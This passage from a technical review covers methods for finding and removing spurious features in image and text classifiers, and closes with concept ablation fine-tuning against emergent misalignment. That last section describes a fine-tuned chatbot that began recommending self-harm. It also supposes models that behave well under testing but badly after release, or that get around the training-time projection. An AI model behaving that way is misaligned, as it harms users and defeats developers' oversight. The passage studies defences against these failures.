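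This definition has the advantage that anyone can test it. Neuhaus and colleagues collected web photographs that show only the spurious feature, and four ImageNet classifiers assigned their examples to the expected wrong class. They used the components to find these photographs, so the examples show that the failure exists but not how often it would occur among all pictures of feeders.

The definition still requires someone to decide what belongs to the class. Neuhaus and colleagues call a water jet a spurious feature shared by fireboats and fountains. This is reasonable for fireboats, but many people would consider the jet part of the fountain.

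For each component, the labeller saw the artificial picture and the five training images that activated it most, all with heatmaps. The instructions were to mark a component as spurious if three conditions held:

1. The artificial picture mainly showed something that doesn't belong to the class.
2. All five training images showed the same thing.
3. The heatmaps lay mostly outside the class object.

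One machine-learning researcher labelled all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, or 45 seconds per class, and marked 337 components as spurious. A second person checked these and rejected 15, which left 322 spurious features in 233 classes. The two agreed on about 96% of the marked components, but this is weak evidence of how often two people would agree independently, because the second person reviewed only components that the first had already marked. Nobody rechecked the other 9,663 or so, so the review could remove false alarms but could not find spurious features that the first person had missed.

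Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2023) did a similar survey of ImageNet for *Spuriosity Rankings*. People annotated 5,000 pairs of a class and a feature, and 630 (12.6%) came out as spurious, compared with about 3% in the survey by Neuhaus and colleagues. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the labellers saw different candidates and only Neuhaus and colleagues required the feature to dominate a picture made to trigger it. But they show how much the count of spurious features in ImageNet depends on the question put to the labeller.

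### Faults that nobody expects

These procedures depend on people recognising faults from pictures and heatmaps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested this with 54 participants in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. The participants failed to identify defective networks from the heatmaps and relied mainly on the networks' predictions.

A 2022 follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations on networks that verifiably relied on a planted signal. The explanations were ineffective at revealing the signal to users who didn't already know about it, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps could also make a network appear to rely on a spurious signal when it didn't.

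Clustering should make visible signals easier to notice, because a watermark stands out more in fifty pictures than in one. Clustering is less likely to help with a faint blur. The web photographs of Neuhaus and colleagues protect better against false alarms, because they test the network's answer directly and need no heatmap.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe how hard detection can be even when the searcher knows what the spurious feature is. They used SpRAy to label the images in small datasets, most of them with 1,000 images and only ten in each of the rarest groups. The labels were almost perfect when the spurious feature was the brightness of the background behind a coloured square. In a set of portraits, a watermark was usually bold if the person was smiling and faint if not. SpRAy put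 30 of the unsmiling portraits into the "bold watermark" group, but only six of them belonged there.

In another dataset, where gender predicted blond hair, Delzer and Bender found no usable clusters for gender. The portraits often grouped by background colour instead. Background colour apparently correlated with hair colour in that sample, so it may have been a second shortcut. Standard clustering algorithms almost never gave usable labels, so they drew the boundaries by hand after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the spurious signal could have reproduced their labels.

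### Making every image look clean, or marked

Once a person has labelled the images that contain an artefact, a repair method can use those labels. Anders and colleagues propose two methods under the name Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). Both record the activations at one layer for images with and without the artefact, and train a linear probe to tell them apart. Taking both sets from the same class helps to keep the features of the class itself out of the result. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, serve as the concept direction $v$, and both methods apply

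$$h(z) = (I - vv^\top)\,z + vv^\top r$$

The first term projects out $v$, and the second puts the activation at the same position along $v$ as a reference point $r$. The methods differ in their choice of $r$ and in whether they retrain the network.

Suppose a network sorts skin lesions by two coordinates. The first is 4 if the picture contains a coloured band-aid and 0 otherwise. The second is 4 for benign lesions and 1 for malignant ones. The network classifies a lesion as benign if the sum is above 3, and the training images show band-aids only next to benign lesions. A malignant lesion next to a band-aid has the activation $(4, 1)$, so the network wrongly classifies it as benign.

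Projective ClArC uses the average clean image as the reference point, here $(0, 4)$, and inserts $h$ into the network as a permanent extra layer. The activation $(4, 1)$ becomes $(0, 1)$, and the network correctly classifies the image as malignant. Clean images are unaffected, and no weights need to change. The method resembles mean ablation, except that the average comes from clean images only, so the inserted value doesn't push predictions towards the artefact's class.

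Augmentative ClArC uses the average image with the artefact, here $(4, 4)$, so it adds a band-aid to everything. A malignant lesion without a band-aid moves from $(0, 1)$ to $(4, 1)$, and the network misclassifies it. The method applies $h$ to a random share of the training activations from all classes and retrains the later layers. Band-aids now accompany malignant lesions too, so training can reduce the error by giving less weight to the first coordinate.

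The layers up to and including the one where $h$ acts must stay frozen. Otherwise the network could encode the band-aid along another direction, as it did in Fel and colleagues' experiments.

Anders and colleagues tested the projective version on ISIC 2019, a collection of skin photographs in which coloured band-aids appear only next to benign moles. Adding the concept direction to every image's activations at the fourth layer lowered the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.30, and the projection brought it back to 0.96. Much of that recovery follows from the test's design, because the projection removes anything along the direction they had just added. They acknowledge this problem, and their heatmaps also show the repaired network relying less on the real band-aids and, at the tenth layer, more on the moles.

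A test on portraits was less successful. The network classified faces as male or female and used shirt collars as a sign of "male". Few women in the data wore visible collars, so Anders and colleagues computed the collar direction from pictures of men. The direction also responded to uncovered ears, and in pictures of women the repair mostly affected the eyes and hairline. The repair also treated a pearl necklace as a collar. At the tenth layer, it corrected 8.4% of the errors on men and 3.1% of those on women, but it turned 0.4% of the correct answers on men and 0.9% of those on women into errors. Because the network had been right 94% of the time, the new errors outnumbered the corrections and overall accuracy fell.

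When Anders and colleagues edited artefacts into ImageNet images, the augmentative version clearly helped against the Chinese characters on cartons and the jigsaw pattern, but made little difference for several smaller or rarer artefacts. Adding the artefact as a concept direction at a well-chosen layer worked better. Simple artefacts needed early layers, and complex ones needed later layers. For a jigsaw puzzle of a panda, the repaired network relied less on the puzzle pieces and more on the panda's head. The method worked as intended, but whether it improved the network depends on whether one counts the pieces as an artefact.

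### Restricting a repair to one class

Projective ClArC changes every image, whether or not it contains the artefact. If the concept direction overlaps with a core feature, clean images lose part of that feature too. The method also can't treat a feature as spurious for one class and legitimate for another.

Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues address this with reactive ClArC in *Reactive Model Correction* (2024). After the network processes an image as usual, the method applies the projection only if a condition holds, for example that the network has predicted the class the artefact favours. In the skin example, an image the network already classifies as malignant would pass through unchanged. The check adds another way to fail, since the method does not correct for the artefact when the condition misses an affected image.

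The repair proposed by Neuhaus and colleagues, SpuFix, acts on the score of one class at a time. If $\mathcal{S}_k$ is the set of components that the labellers marked as spurious for class $k$, the new score is

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in \mathcal{S}_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\, 0\}$$

If the feeder component adds 3.64 to the "hummingbird" score, SpuFix subtracts 3.64. If it contributes −1, SpuFix leaves the score unchanged, because Neuhaus and colleagues think negative contributions mean something different. SpuFix doesn't change the scores of other classes, so the classifier is more likely to predict "bee" when a bee sits on the feeder.

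SpuFix needs no retraining and no labels beyond the marks on the components. To transfer it to a different network, the method finds, for each marked component, the direction in that network's weighted activations that varies most closely with $\alpha_l$ across the training images of the class. Neuhaus and colleagues report that the method consistently reduces the dependence on harmful features with a negligible effect on test accuracy. The small effect on accuracy is plausible because ordinary test images of hummingbirds usually contain a hummingbird, so the score often stays high enough without the feeder.

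### Five repairs compared on scarce data

Delzer and Bender compared five repairs under difficult conditions. Besides projective ClArC, they tested Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which retrains the last layer on balanced data, and Group DRO, the worst-group training of Sagawa and colleagues, which they applied to an already trained network. A fourth, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), retrains the network with a penalty on the gradient of its output along the concept direction, much like the Gradient penalty of Fel and colleagues.

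The fifth, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), works on the training data:

1. An image generator changes each image slightly until the network changes its answer, for example from "not smiling" to "smiling".
2. A teacher looks at the new image. If the mouth has changed, the network's new answer is right, and the method discards the image.
3. If only the watermark has changed, the person is still not smiling. The image joins the training set with its original label.
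4. The network trains on the enlarged set, which now contains more unsmiling people with bold watermarks.

The methods need different things in advance.

| Method | What it changes | What someone must supply |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | The last layer | Labels of the spurious feature for a balanced sample with images from every group |
| Group DRO | All weights | Such labels for all training and validation images, with every group present |
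| Projective ClArC | The activations at one layer | Such labels for a representative sample, and one class that appears both with and without the feature |
| RR-ClArC | The training objective | The same as for projective ClArC |
| CFKD | The training data | A teacher who can classify the generated images correctly |

Only CFKD can work under perfect confounding, because it creates the missing combinations itself. But with four generated images for each of 1,000 originals, a human teacher would have to judge 4,000 images, which is more work than labeling the spurious feature in the originals. Delzer and Bender instead used a second network trained on balanced data as the teacher, so CFKD indirectly benefited from examples that the other methods didn't have. Bender is also the first author of the paper that introduced CFKD.

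The comparison covers five image collections. In Squares, the network must classify a square by its brightness, and the background is the spurious signal. Smiling uses the portraits with watermarks. In Blond, gender is the spurious signal for hair colour. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer, taken at two hospitals and differing in colour between them. Follicles contains images of ovarian follicles, whose size is a misleading clue to their stage of development.

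Delzer and Bender made two versions of each collection except Follicles, which has only 1,507 images. In the symmetric version, the spurious signal matches the class in 98% of images. In the asymmetric version, one class has the signal in half of its images and the other in 2%. The table gives the average of the four groups' accuracies. Methods that need labels of the spurious feature were given the true ones. The last row is a simple mean of the nine figures above it, and the repairs appear in descending order of that mean.

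| Dataset | Unrepaired | CFKD | RR-ClArC | Projective ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | **94.5** | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | **92.4** | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | **79.6** | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | **86.6** | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | **79.1** | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
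| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | **87.2** | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | **81.3** | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | **81.8** |
| Follicles | 72.5 | **83.9** | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD did best in six of nine cases, but on asymmetric Camelyon17 worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender couldn't find the cause, because judging whether a generated tissue image is realistic takes an expert.

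DFR's weak results are partly due to the set-up. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend retraining the last layer on images that the network hasn't seen. Delzer and Bender had none to spare, so they reused 32 training images, eight from each group. The network usually classified nearly all of these correctly already, so retraining had almost no error to reduce. On Follicles, DFR had 372 images and came within 1.2 points of CFKD.

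A more general problem was choosing among the many settings of each method. Except on Follicles, the validation data had only two images in each of the rarest groups, so accuracy in such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A single image could change the average over the four groups by 12.5 points, more than most of the differences between neighbouring columns in the table. The Follicles validation set was also small, and the setting chosen there for projective ClArC scored 76.6% on the test data. Another setting that differed only in how it computed the concept direction would have scored 81.1%.

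SpRAy's labels were good enough to use in only five of the nine cases. When RR-ClArC used them instead of the true labels, its score on Follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below that of the unrepaired network. On symmetric Squares its score rose from 79.6% to 86.8%, even though SpRAy's labels there were nearly identical to the true ones, which suggests that chance accounts for part of the ranking. Delzer and Bender advise reading the results as practical trends rather than as a fixed ranking.

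The ranking of methods also depends on the dataset. DFR comes first on asymmetric Camelyon17 and last on five of the other eight datasets. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) find that standard benchmarks disagree substantially, and methods that do best on one can perform poorly on another. They conclude that some benchmarks don't meaningfully measure how well a method repairs a model, and advise developers to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem. To follow this advice, a developer must already know a good deal about the spurious feature, including how strongly it correlates with the label and how many counterexamples the data contain.

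## Human judgement of features in a text classifier

SpuFix uses a person's labels directly to repair an image classifier. Marks and colleagues do the same for text with SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), in which a person looks at what each important latent responds to and ablates the latents that seem irrelevant to the task. They tested it on the biographies of male professors and female nurses, in which gender and profession are perfectly confounded.

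### From 67 latents to 12

The classifier is a linear probe that reads Pythia-70M's activations near the last layer, averaged over all the words of a biography. Training changes only the probe, not the language model.

The classifier's accuracies on the balanced test set, 61.9% for profession and 87.4% for gender, are enough to work out how it treats people who fit the training data and people who don't. Let $A$ be its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and $B$ its accuracy on female professors and male nurses. For the latter, an answer that is wrong about the profession is right about the gender, so

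$$\text{profession} = \frac{A + B}{2}, \qquad \text{gender} = \frac{A + (1 - B)}{2}$$

This gives $A = 99.3\%$ and $B = 24.5\%$. The classifier is almost perfect on the kinds of people it was trained on, but misclassifies about three in four of the others.

SHIFT first ranks latents by their indirect effect on $m = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct training label. If zeroing a latent lowers $p$ from 0.9 to 0.6, $m$ rises from 0.11 to 0.51, an effect of 0.4. Marks and colleagues kept the 67 latents with an estimated effect above 0.1 in either direction. The ranking can't separate profession from gender, because every profession label in this training set also identifies gender, so latents for "she" and "nurse" can both rank high.

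Marks and colleagues inspected all 67 latents. For each one, they looked at which passages in a large collection of general text activated it most, and which words changed most in probability when it was ablated. They judged 55 latents irrelevant to the task and ablated them, leaving 12. They used no labels beyond those in the original training set.

They also tried the same with neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. One influential neuron responded to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to words in sentences with capital letters or numbers. They couldn't tell whether it had more to do with gender or with profession. Crowdworkers rated interpretability from 0 to 100, giving the 30 most influential latents an average of 81.5 and the 30 most influential neurons an average of 36.0.

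### Results on balanced data

Marks and colleagues compared SHIFT with four other classifiers. The oracle is a probe trained on balanced data with the true professions. For the two "skylines", they used the balanced set's gender labels to find the 55 latents or 55 neurons with the largest effect on gender accuracy, and ablated them. They call latents "features", so the latent version is the "feature skyline". The concept bottleneck is a probe that receives only a biography's similarity to 20 hand-picked words, such as "hospital" and "tenure". The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two with the formulas above.

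| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Male professors, female nurses | Female professors, male nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 98.7% | 52.3% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 93.4% | 73.2% |
| Feature skyline | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 92.8% | 84.2% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
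| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

The predictions of a classifier that ignores gender would match gender 50% of the time, so SHIFT removed most of the dependence. As in Khani and Liang's experiments, accuracy fell for people who fit the correlation, here by about 7 points. The oracle is no more accurate for these people, so the loss is hardly a defect of the repair. The original classifier had been right about many of them because of their gender.

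Retraining can only change how the probe weighs what is left, because the 55 latents stay ablated and the language model stays frozen. This limits the risk of retraining on the same biographies, in which gender predicts every label. After retraining, gender accuracy fell a little further, and accuracy on the worst group came within three points of the oracle's.

The concept bottleneck also relies on a person's judgement, but the person lists what the classifier may use instead of what it may not. Some gender information still reached the classifier, perhaps because a word like "nurse" is associated with women in the language model's activations.

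### What the feature skyline can confirm

Marks and colleagues cite the match between SHIFT and the feature skyline as evidence that their judgements were highly informative. The two are almost equal in average accuracy. SHIFT appears to be 13 points better in the worst group, but the skyline's reported 62.9% for that group is inconsistent with its other two figures if the four groups are equally large. The skyline's accuracy on female professors and male nurses averages 84.2%, so if one of these groups were at 62.9%, the other would have to be at 105.5%. Male professors and female nurses also average too high for either group to be at 62.9%. If the two averages are right, the skyline's accuracy in its worst group is at least 68.4%, and SHIFT's lead is at most about 8 points.

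The comparison does support a narrower claim. People read the latents and chose a set to remove without any gender labels that differed from the profession labels, and removing that set worked as well as removing the set chosen with such labels. That is a considerable achievement when gender and profession are perfectly confounded.

Comparing SHIFT with the skyline can't confirm that gender was the right thing to remove, because the skyline assumes it was. Suppose someone wanted to estimate the share of women among a conference's speakers from their biographies. They could train a classifier on the same biographies of male professors and female nurses, with the same labels. A person applying SHIFT would then ablate the latents for nursing and academia and keep those for pronouns, and the matching skyline would remove the latents with the largest effect on profession accuracy. SHIFT and the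 skyline might agree just as well in this case.

The skyline is not an upper limit either, despite its name. It ranks latents by their individual effects, so it can miss latents that duplicate each other's effects, and it selects 55 latents to match the human judges' count.

### What another judge might have decided

One of the latents shown in the appendix responds to female-related words in biographies of women, and makes words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. Marks and colleagues ablated it because it probably contributes to the preference for gender. Anyone who thinks a profession classifier should ignore gender would agree with removing it. Someone who only wanted accurate answers on more biographies from the same source would keep it, since gender predicts the profession perfectly there.

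Another latent responds to words related to nursing, including "nurse" and the abbreviation "RN". They kept it because it probably relates to the profession. There is a case against this choice, though it too seems obvious. The classifier doesn't see the opening sentence with the job title, but if "nurse" appears again later, this latent lets it identify the profession from that word alone. A judge who wanted a model that recognises nursing from a description of the work could reasonably ablate the latent. Any single word that predicts the label is also spurious by the criterion of Gardner and colleagues.

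A third latent responds to passages about science and academia. Suppose that nursing words add 2 to the score, academic words subtract 2, and a positive score means "nurse". A nurse who publishes research and a professor of nursing both score 0. Ablating the academic latent raises both scores to 2, so the classifier labels both people as nurses, which is correct only for the first. Whether the latent is relevant depends on which of these people the judge has in mind.

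Judges can also misread a latent. Marks and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers often described latents by topic, such as text about politics, and overlooked grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns. These crowdworkers were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, and Marks and colleagues expect that a random sample of people would give more varied answers.

In SHIFT, a judge reads the latents and decides whether each one is relevant to the task. This is the judge's only instruction, so the standard of correctness comes from the judge's own idea of what the task is.

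### A language model as judge

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated SHIFT for a different purpose, to compare sparse autoencoders. They reasoned that if ablating a few latents repairs a classifier, the autoencoder must have separated the two concepts well. Reading latents by hand is too slow for testing many autoencoders, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, instead.

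For each influential latent, the model receives the five passages that most activated the latent and a list of words that the latent promotes. It then scores how strongly the latent relates to each of several concepts, including gender and several professions, from 0 (no connection) to 4 (a clear connection). Karvonen and colleagues ablate the influential latents that the model scores as unrelated to the concept they want to keep.

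The researchers, not the language model, therefore decide whether gender matters for recognising a profession when they name the wanted concept. They also set the scoring standard through the examples in the prompt. One example gives the top score for "filmmaker" to a latent for words about radio and television, with passages about a pirate radio station in Dublin and an American news executive. A stricter person might not accept a radio station as evidence that someone makes films.

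To check the model's ratings, Karvonen and colleagues labelled 60 examples by hand and revised the prompt after looking at cases where their ratings differed from the model's. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was then 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If two judges would agree on half the cases by chance, these values correspond to 72% and 79% agreement. Agreement on new latents could be lower, because the researchers had adjusted the prompt to reduce disagreements. The model's typical mistake was to score a related latent 0. When it misses a latent's relation to profession, which the classifier is meant to use, the procedure ablates a latent that it should keep.

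### Replacing the judge with labels

Karvonen and colleagues also offer a version without a judge. They train a probe $w$ on labels for the unwanted concept and rank each latent $i$ by

$$I_i = \langle v_i, w\rangle\,\big(\bar f_i^{\,\text{with}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{without}}\big)$$

where $v_i$ is the latent's direction and the $\bar f_i$ are its average strengths on texts with and without the concept. If $\langle v_i, w\rangle$ is 0.5 and the latent averages 3 on women's biographies and 1 on men's, its rank score is 1. A latent that is equally strong on both scores 0, however active it is. They ablate the latents with the largest scores in either direction and measure the result by

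$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{abl}}$ are the biased classifier's accuracies on the wanted concept before and after the ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on that concept. The figures from the original SHIFT experiment give $S = (88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9) = 0.86$, so SHIFT achieved 86% of the possible improvement. The neuron skyline scores 0.44. The feature skyline also scores 0.86, because the score depends only on average accuracy, not worst-group accuracy.

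In this version, the standard comes from two sets of labels. Labels for the unwanted concept determine what to ablate, and labels for the wanted concept determine what counts as an improvement. On Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, scores with and without filtering by a language model correlated strongly across autoencoders (r = 0.81), and Karvonen and colleagues consider the faster version, without the filter, a good substitute. That is reasonable for comparing autoencoders, but using it to repair a classifier gives up SHIFT's main advantage, that nobody has to know the unwanted signal in advance.

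The formula works equally well with the concepts swapped. Probes on Pythia-70M relied mostly on gender, but probes on Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession, so their profession accuracy had little room to improve. For Gemma, Karvonen and colleagues therefore ablated latents for profession and counted the rise in gender accuracy as success. The table gives the best result from any of their autoencoders.

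| Model and professions | Signal removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor or nurse | Gender | 77% → 52% | 72% → 91% |
| Pythia-70M, architect or journalist | Gender | 86% → 53% | 63% → 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor or nurse | Profession | 64% → 83% | 86% → 65% |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect or journalist | Profession | 69% → 94% | 80% → 55% |

The Gemma classifiers are better at predicting people's gender and worse at predicting their jobs, which presumably nobody wants. They can still be used to test an autoencoder, since removing either concept shows whether the autoencoder separates the two. A high score is therefore evidence of a clean separation, but not that the removed concept was spurious for anyone's actual task. The training settings also affected which concept the probe relied on more. With large training batches, the Gemma probe's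 gender accuracy stayed below 55%.

### Better autoencoders on the same task

The original experiment needed many autoencoders, placed at several points in each layer. Karvonen and colleagues repeated it with 16 of the same type and raised profession accuracy from 59% to 88%. A single TopK autoencoder, a newer type that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input, reached 90%.

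Using only the autoencoder at the model's input gave 86%. Each word still has the same activation in every context there, so ablating latents is close to deleting words such as "she" from the text, and most of the repair may not have required examining the model's deeper layers. However, the result applies to one small model and one pair of professions, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found that gender remained partly predictable after they deleted such words.

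*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 200 autoencoders on eight measures, including this score, which it calls "spurious correlation removal". It focuses on ablations of 20 latents, few enough for a person to inspect by hand. On Gemma-2-2B, the type of autoencoder that Marks and colleagues had used scored worst, and the Matryoshka type, which learns general and specific concepts at the same time, scored best. The Matryoshka type had no such advantage on the smaller Pythia-160M.

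For most types, the score fell as the number of latents grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a larger dictionary splits one concept into many narrow latents. "Gender" might become separate latents for pronouns, first names and family words, and ablating 20 of them would leave the rest active. However, individual latents became easier for a language model to describe. A human judge with a larger dictionary may therefore understand each latent better but miss more of the concept.

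In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tried to improve the dictionary by specialising it. They used five example biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens of similar text from a general collection, then trained existing autoencoders further on that text. They report a 12.5% increase in worst-group accuracy on the professor and nurse task.

Instead of using human judgement, they ranked latents by their effect on gender accuracy, as in the feature skyline. They tried ablating between 1 and 200 of them and chose the number that gave the best profession accuracy on a development set. Labels therefore supplied the standard of correctness at both steps, with gender labels used for the ranking and profession labels for the number to ablate. The gain is evidence that specialised autoencoders contain better latents for this repair, but a person without those labels might not find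 them.

### Finding shortcuts in chest X-rays

Fel and colleagues tried to automate the discovery of spurious features. They trained a classifier to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on 1,152 X-rays from the CheXpert collection. Half showed both a collapsed lung and a chest tube, and the other half showed neither. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a frozen X-ray network and selected the 120 latents that best separated the two halves. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then scored each latent from 0 to 10, based on the five training X-rays that activated it most, with the relevant regions highlighted.

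They compared two prompts. One explains that every pneumothorax case in the training data has a chest tube, and asks how specifically the latent marks a tube, drain, catheter or line. The other doesn't mention chest tubes and asks how spurious the highlighted structure is. With a cutoff of 8, the tube prompt selected 24 latents and the general prompt 38, with 18 in common. The general prompt selected some latents for chest tubes and others for heart-monitor leads, image borders and printed side markers, which are the same kind of clue as the metal token in the pneumonia X-rays.

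To turn these latents into directions they could penalise, Fel and colleagues scored 600 X-rays by how active the selected latents were. They did this separately for patients with and without a pneumothorax, and in each group paired the top 40% with the bottom 40%. The average difference over the 240 pairs gave one direction. They found that adding seven more directions in which the pairs differed worked better than using this one alone.

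This space contained nearly all of the direction computed from real chest-tube labels. For both prompts, a unit vector in that direction had a projection of length 0.98 onto the space, compared with about 0.10 for a space spanned by eight random directions in 768 dimensions. So the general prompt led to the chest-tube direction without mentioning chest tubes.

Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data, which is only slightly better than chance. Penalising reliance on the eight directions matched or exceeded balanced training in several cases. But the test set has only 25 patients per group, so a single patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 points, and small differences mean little.

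Nobody told the model which latents to reject, but the general prompt defines legitimate evidence. It lists the visible edge of the collapsed lung and regions without lung markings as real signs of pneumothorax, and medical devices, borders, positioning and findings that "merely tend to co-occur" as spurious. This definition is a written version of the relevance criterion, and parts of it are open to dispute. A radiologist could argue, for example, that a bedside X-ray indicates a seriously ill patient and that a careful reader would take this into account.

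Fel and colleagues also used chest-tube labels to balance their sample and tune the repair, though not to pair the X-rays. They drew the 600 X-rays from a sample balanced with these labels, with 150 for each combination of disease and tube. They chose settings such as the number of directions by worst-group accuracy on validation data, where the labels defined the groups. Someone who didn't already suspect the chest tube could have run the language model over the latents, but could not have assembled that sample or tuned the repair this way.

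## Ablating unwanted concepts while a language model is fine-tuned

A biography classifier makes an error when it labels a professor as a nurse. When a language model writes text, there is often no single right answer, so an "error" is usually behaviour that its developers didn't intend and that appears on inputs unlike the training data. In one well-known case, researchers fine-tuned a chatbot (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to write code with security holes, and it also began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as recommending self-harm. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

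The training examples contain only code, so a model that writes insecure code but is otherwise harmless fits them as well as one that has become malicious in general. A developer who notices the problem can add examples of harmless answers. But kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, point out that some models might behave well during testing and badly only after release, so the developer wouldn't know what to add. Their method, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), leaves the data unchanged and limits which concepts the model can use during training.

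### Projecting a concept out during training

With principal component analysis, the procedure is as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way, and compare its activations with those of the original model. The texts can be training examples or the fine-tuned model's replies to generic chat prompts.
2. Compute the principal components of the differences, which are the directions along which fine-tuning changed the activations most.
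3. Have someone read the texts that lie furthest along each direction, at both ends, and mark the directions that represent an unwanted concept.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the same data, with the marked directions projected out.
5. Remove the projection and use the model as normal.

Alternatively, the person reads a short list of SAE latents, as in SHIFT. The projection used in concept erasure removes all the marked directions at once. During training, it also removes them from the gradient that passes back to earlier layers, so those layers get no direct signal to strengthen the concept at that point. Later layers get no values from which to learn to use the concept.

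A toy model shows why the projection can be removed after training. Suppose $a_1$ is 1 when the user asks for code, $a_2$ is 1 when the context suggests malice, and the model's tendency to write something harmful is $w_1a_1 + w_2a_2$. Both weights start at 0, and every training example has $a = (1, 1)$ and requires an output of 2. Ordinary training raises both weights equally, to $(1, 1)$, so a question that doesn't ask for code, with $a = (0, 1)$, gets an output of 1. If training projects out $a_2$, then $w_2$ gets no gradient and the weights become $(2, 0)$. Once the projection is removed, the model still outputs 2 on the code examples but outputs 0 on the question that doesn't ask for code.

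Ablating $a_2$ in the ordinarily trained model would also give 0 on that question, but the output on code would drop from 2 to 1. With ablation during training, the rest of the model learns to do the task without $a_2$. However, if $w_2$ had started at 0.5, it would still be 0.5 after fine-tuning. In this toy model, CAFT prevents the model from learning to use the concept during fine-tuning but doesn't remove any earlier use. SHIFT, in contrast, keeps its latents switched off in the finished classifier.

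### Insecure code, pronouns and paired questions

kh4dien and colleagues tested CAFT on three tasks. In each, at least two rules fit all the training data.

| Task | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Concepts they found and ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Write insecure code and behave normally otherwise | Be harmful in general | Misaligned concepts, including some active on text about illegal activities, violence or secrets |
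| Pronouns | Choose the pronoun that fits the grammar | Follow the link between gender and profession | Gender and profession |
| Paired questions | Answer one of two multiple-choice questions | Answer the other | Question topics, such as sports or sentiment |

For insecure code, kh4dien and colleagues used two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, and measured misaligned answers to general questions and the vulnerability of the code. They summarise the result as a tenfold reduction in misalignment. Ablating principal components reduced misalignment 18-fold for Qwen and 6-fold for Mistral, and both models could still write insecure code. Ablating SAE latents also reduced misalignment, but by less.

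To test whether the projection reduced misalignment simply by making the models learn less, kh4dien and colleagues trained other models on fewer examples of insecure code. The CAFT models were much less misaligned than these models at the same level of code vulnerability. Ablating the directions the researchers had picked also worked better than ablating random directions or the top-ranked ones, so their reading of the texts helped.

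The pronoun task resembles the task with biographies of professors and nurses. In an invented example, the sentence "The nurse said ___ was tired" offers the options "she" and "him", and both grammar and stereotype favour "she". The test reverses the correlation, for example by offering "he" and "her", so that grammar favours "he" and stereotype favours "her". After ordinary fine-tuning, the models followed the wrong rule on this task and on most versions of the paired questions. CAFT raised accuracy on the reversed test, in some cases from near 0% to near 100%. Here SAE latents worked better than principal components.

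CAFT failed on a pair of questions, one about subject–verb agreement and the other about pronouns. Both are about grammar, and the researchers found it difficult to isolate directions for one without the other. More training wouldn't fix this, because the problem is finding the right direction. kh4dien and colleagues also warn that the model may get around the projection, as in the re-encoding experiments, or learn a different unwanted rule that nobody thought to block.

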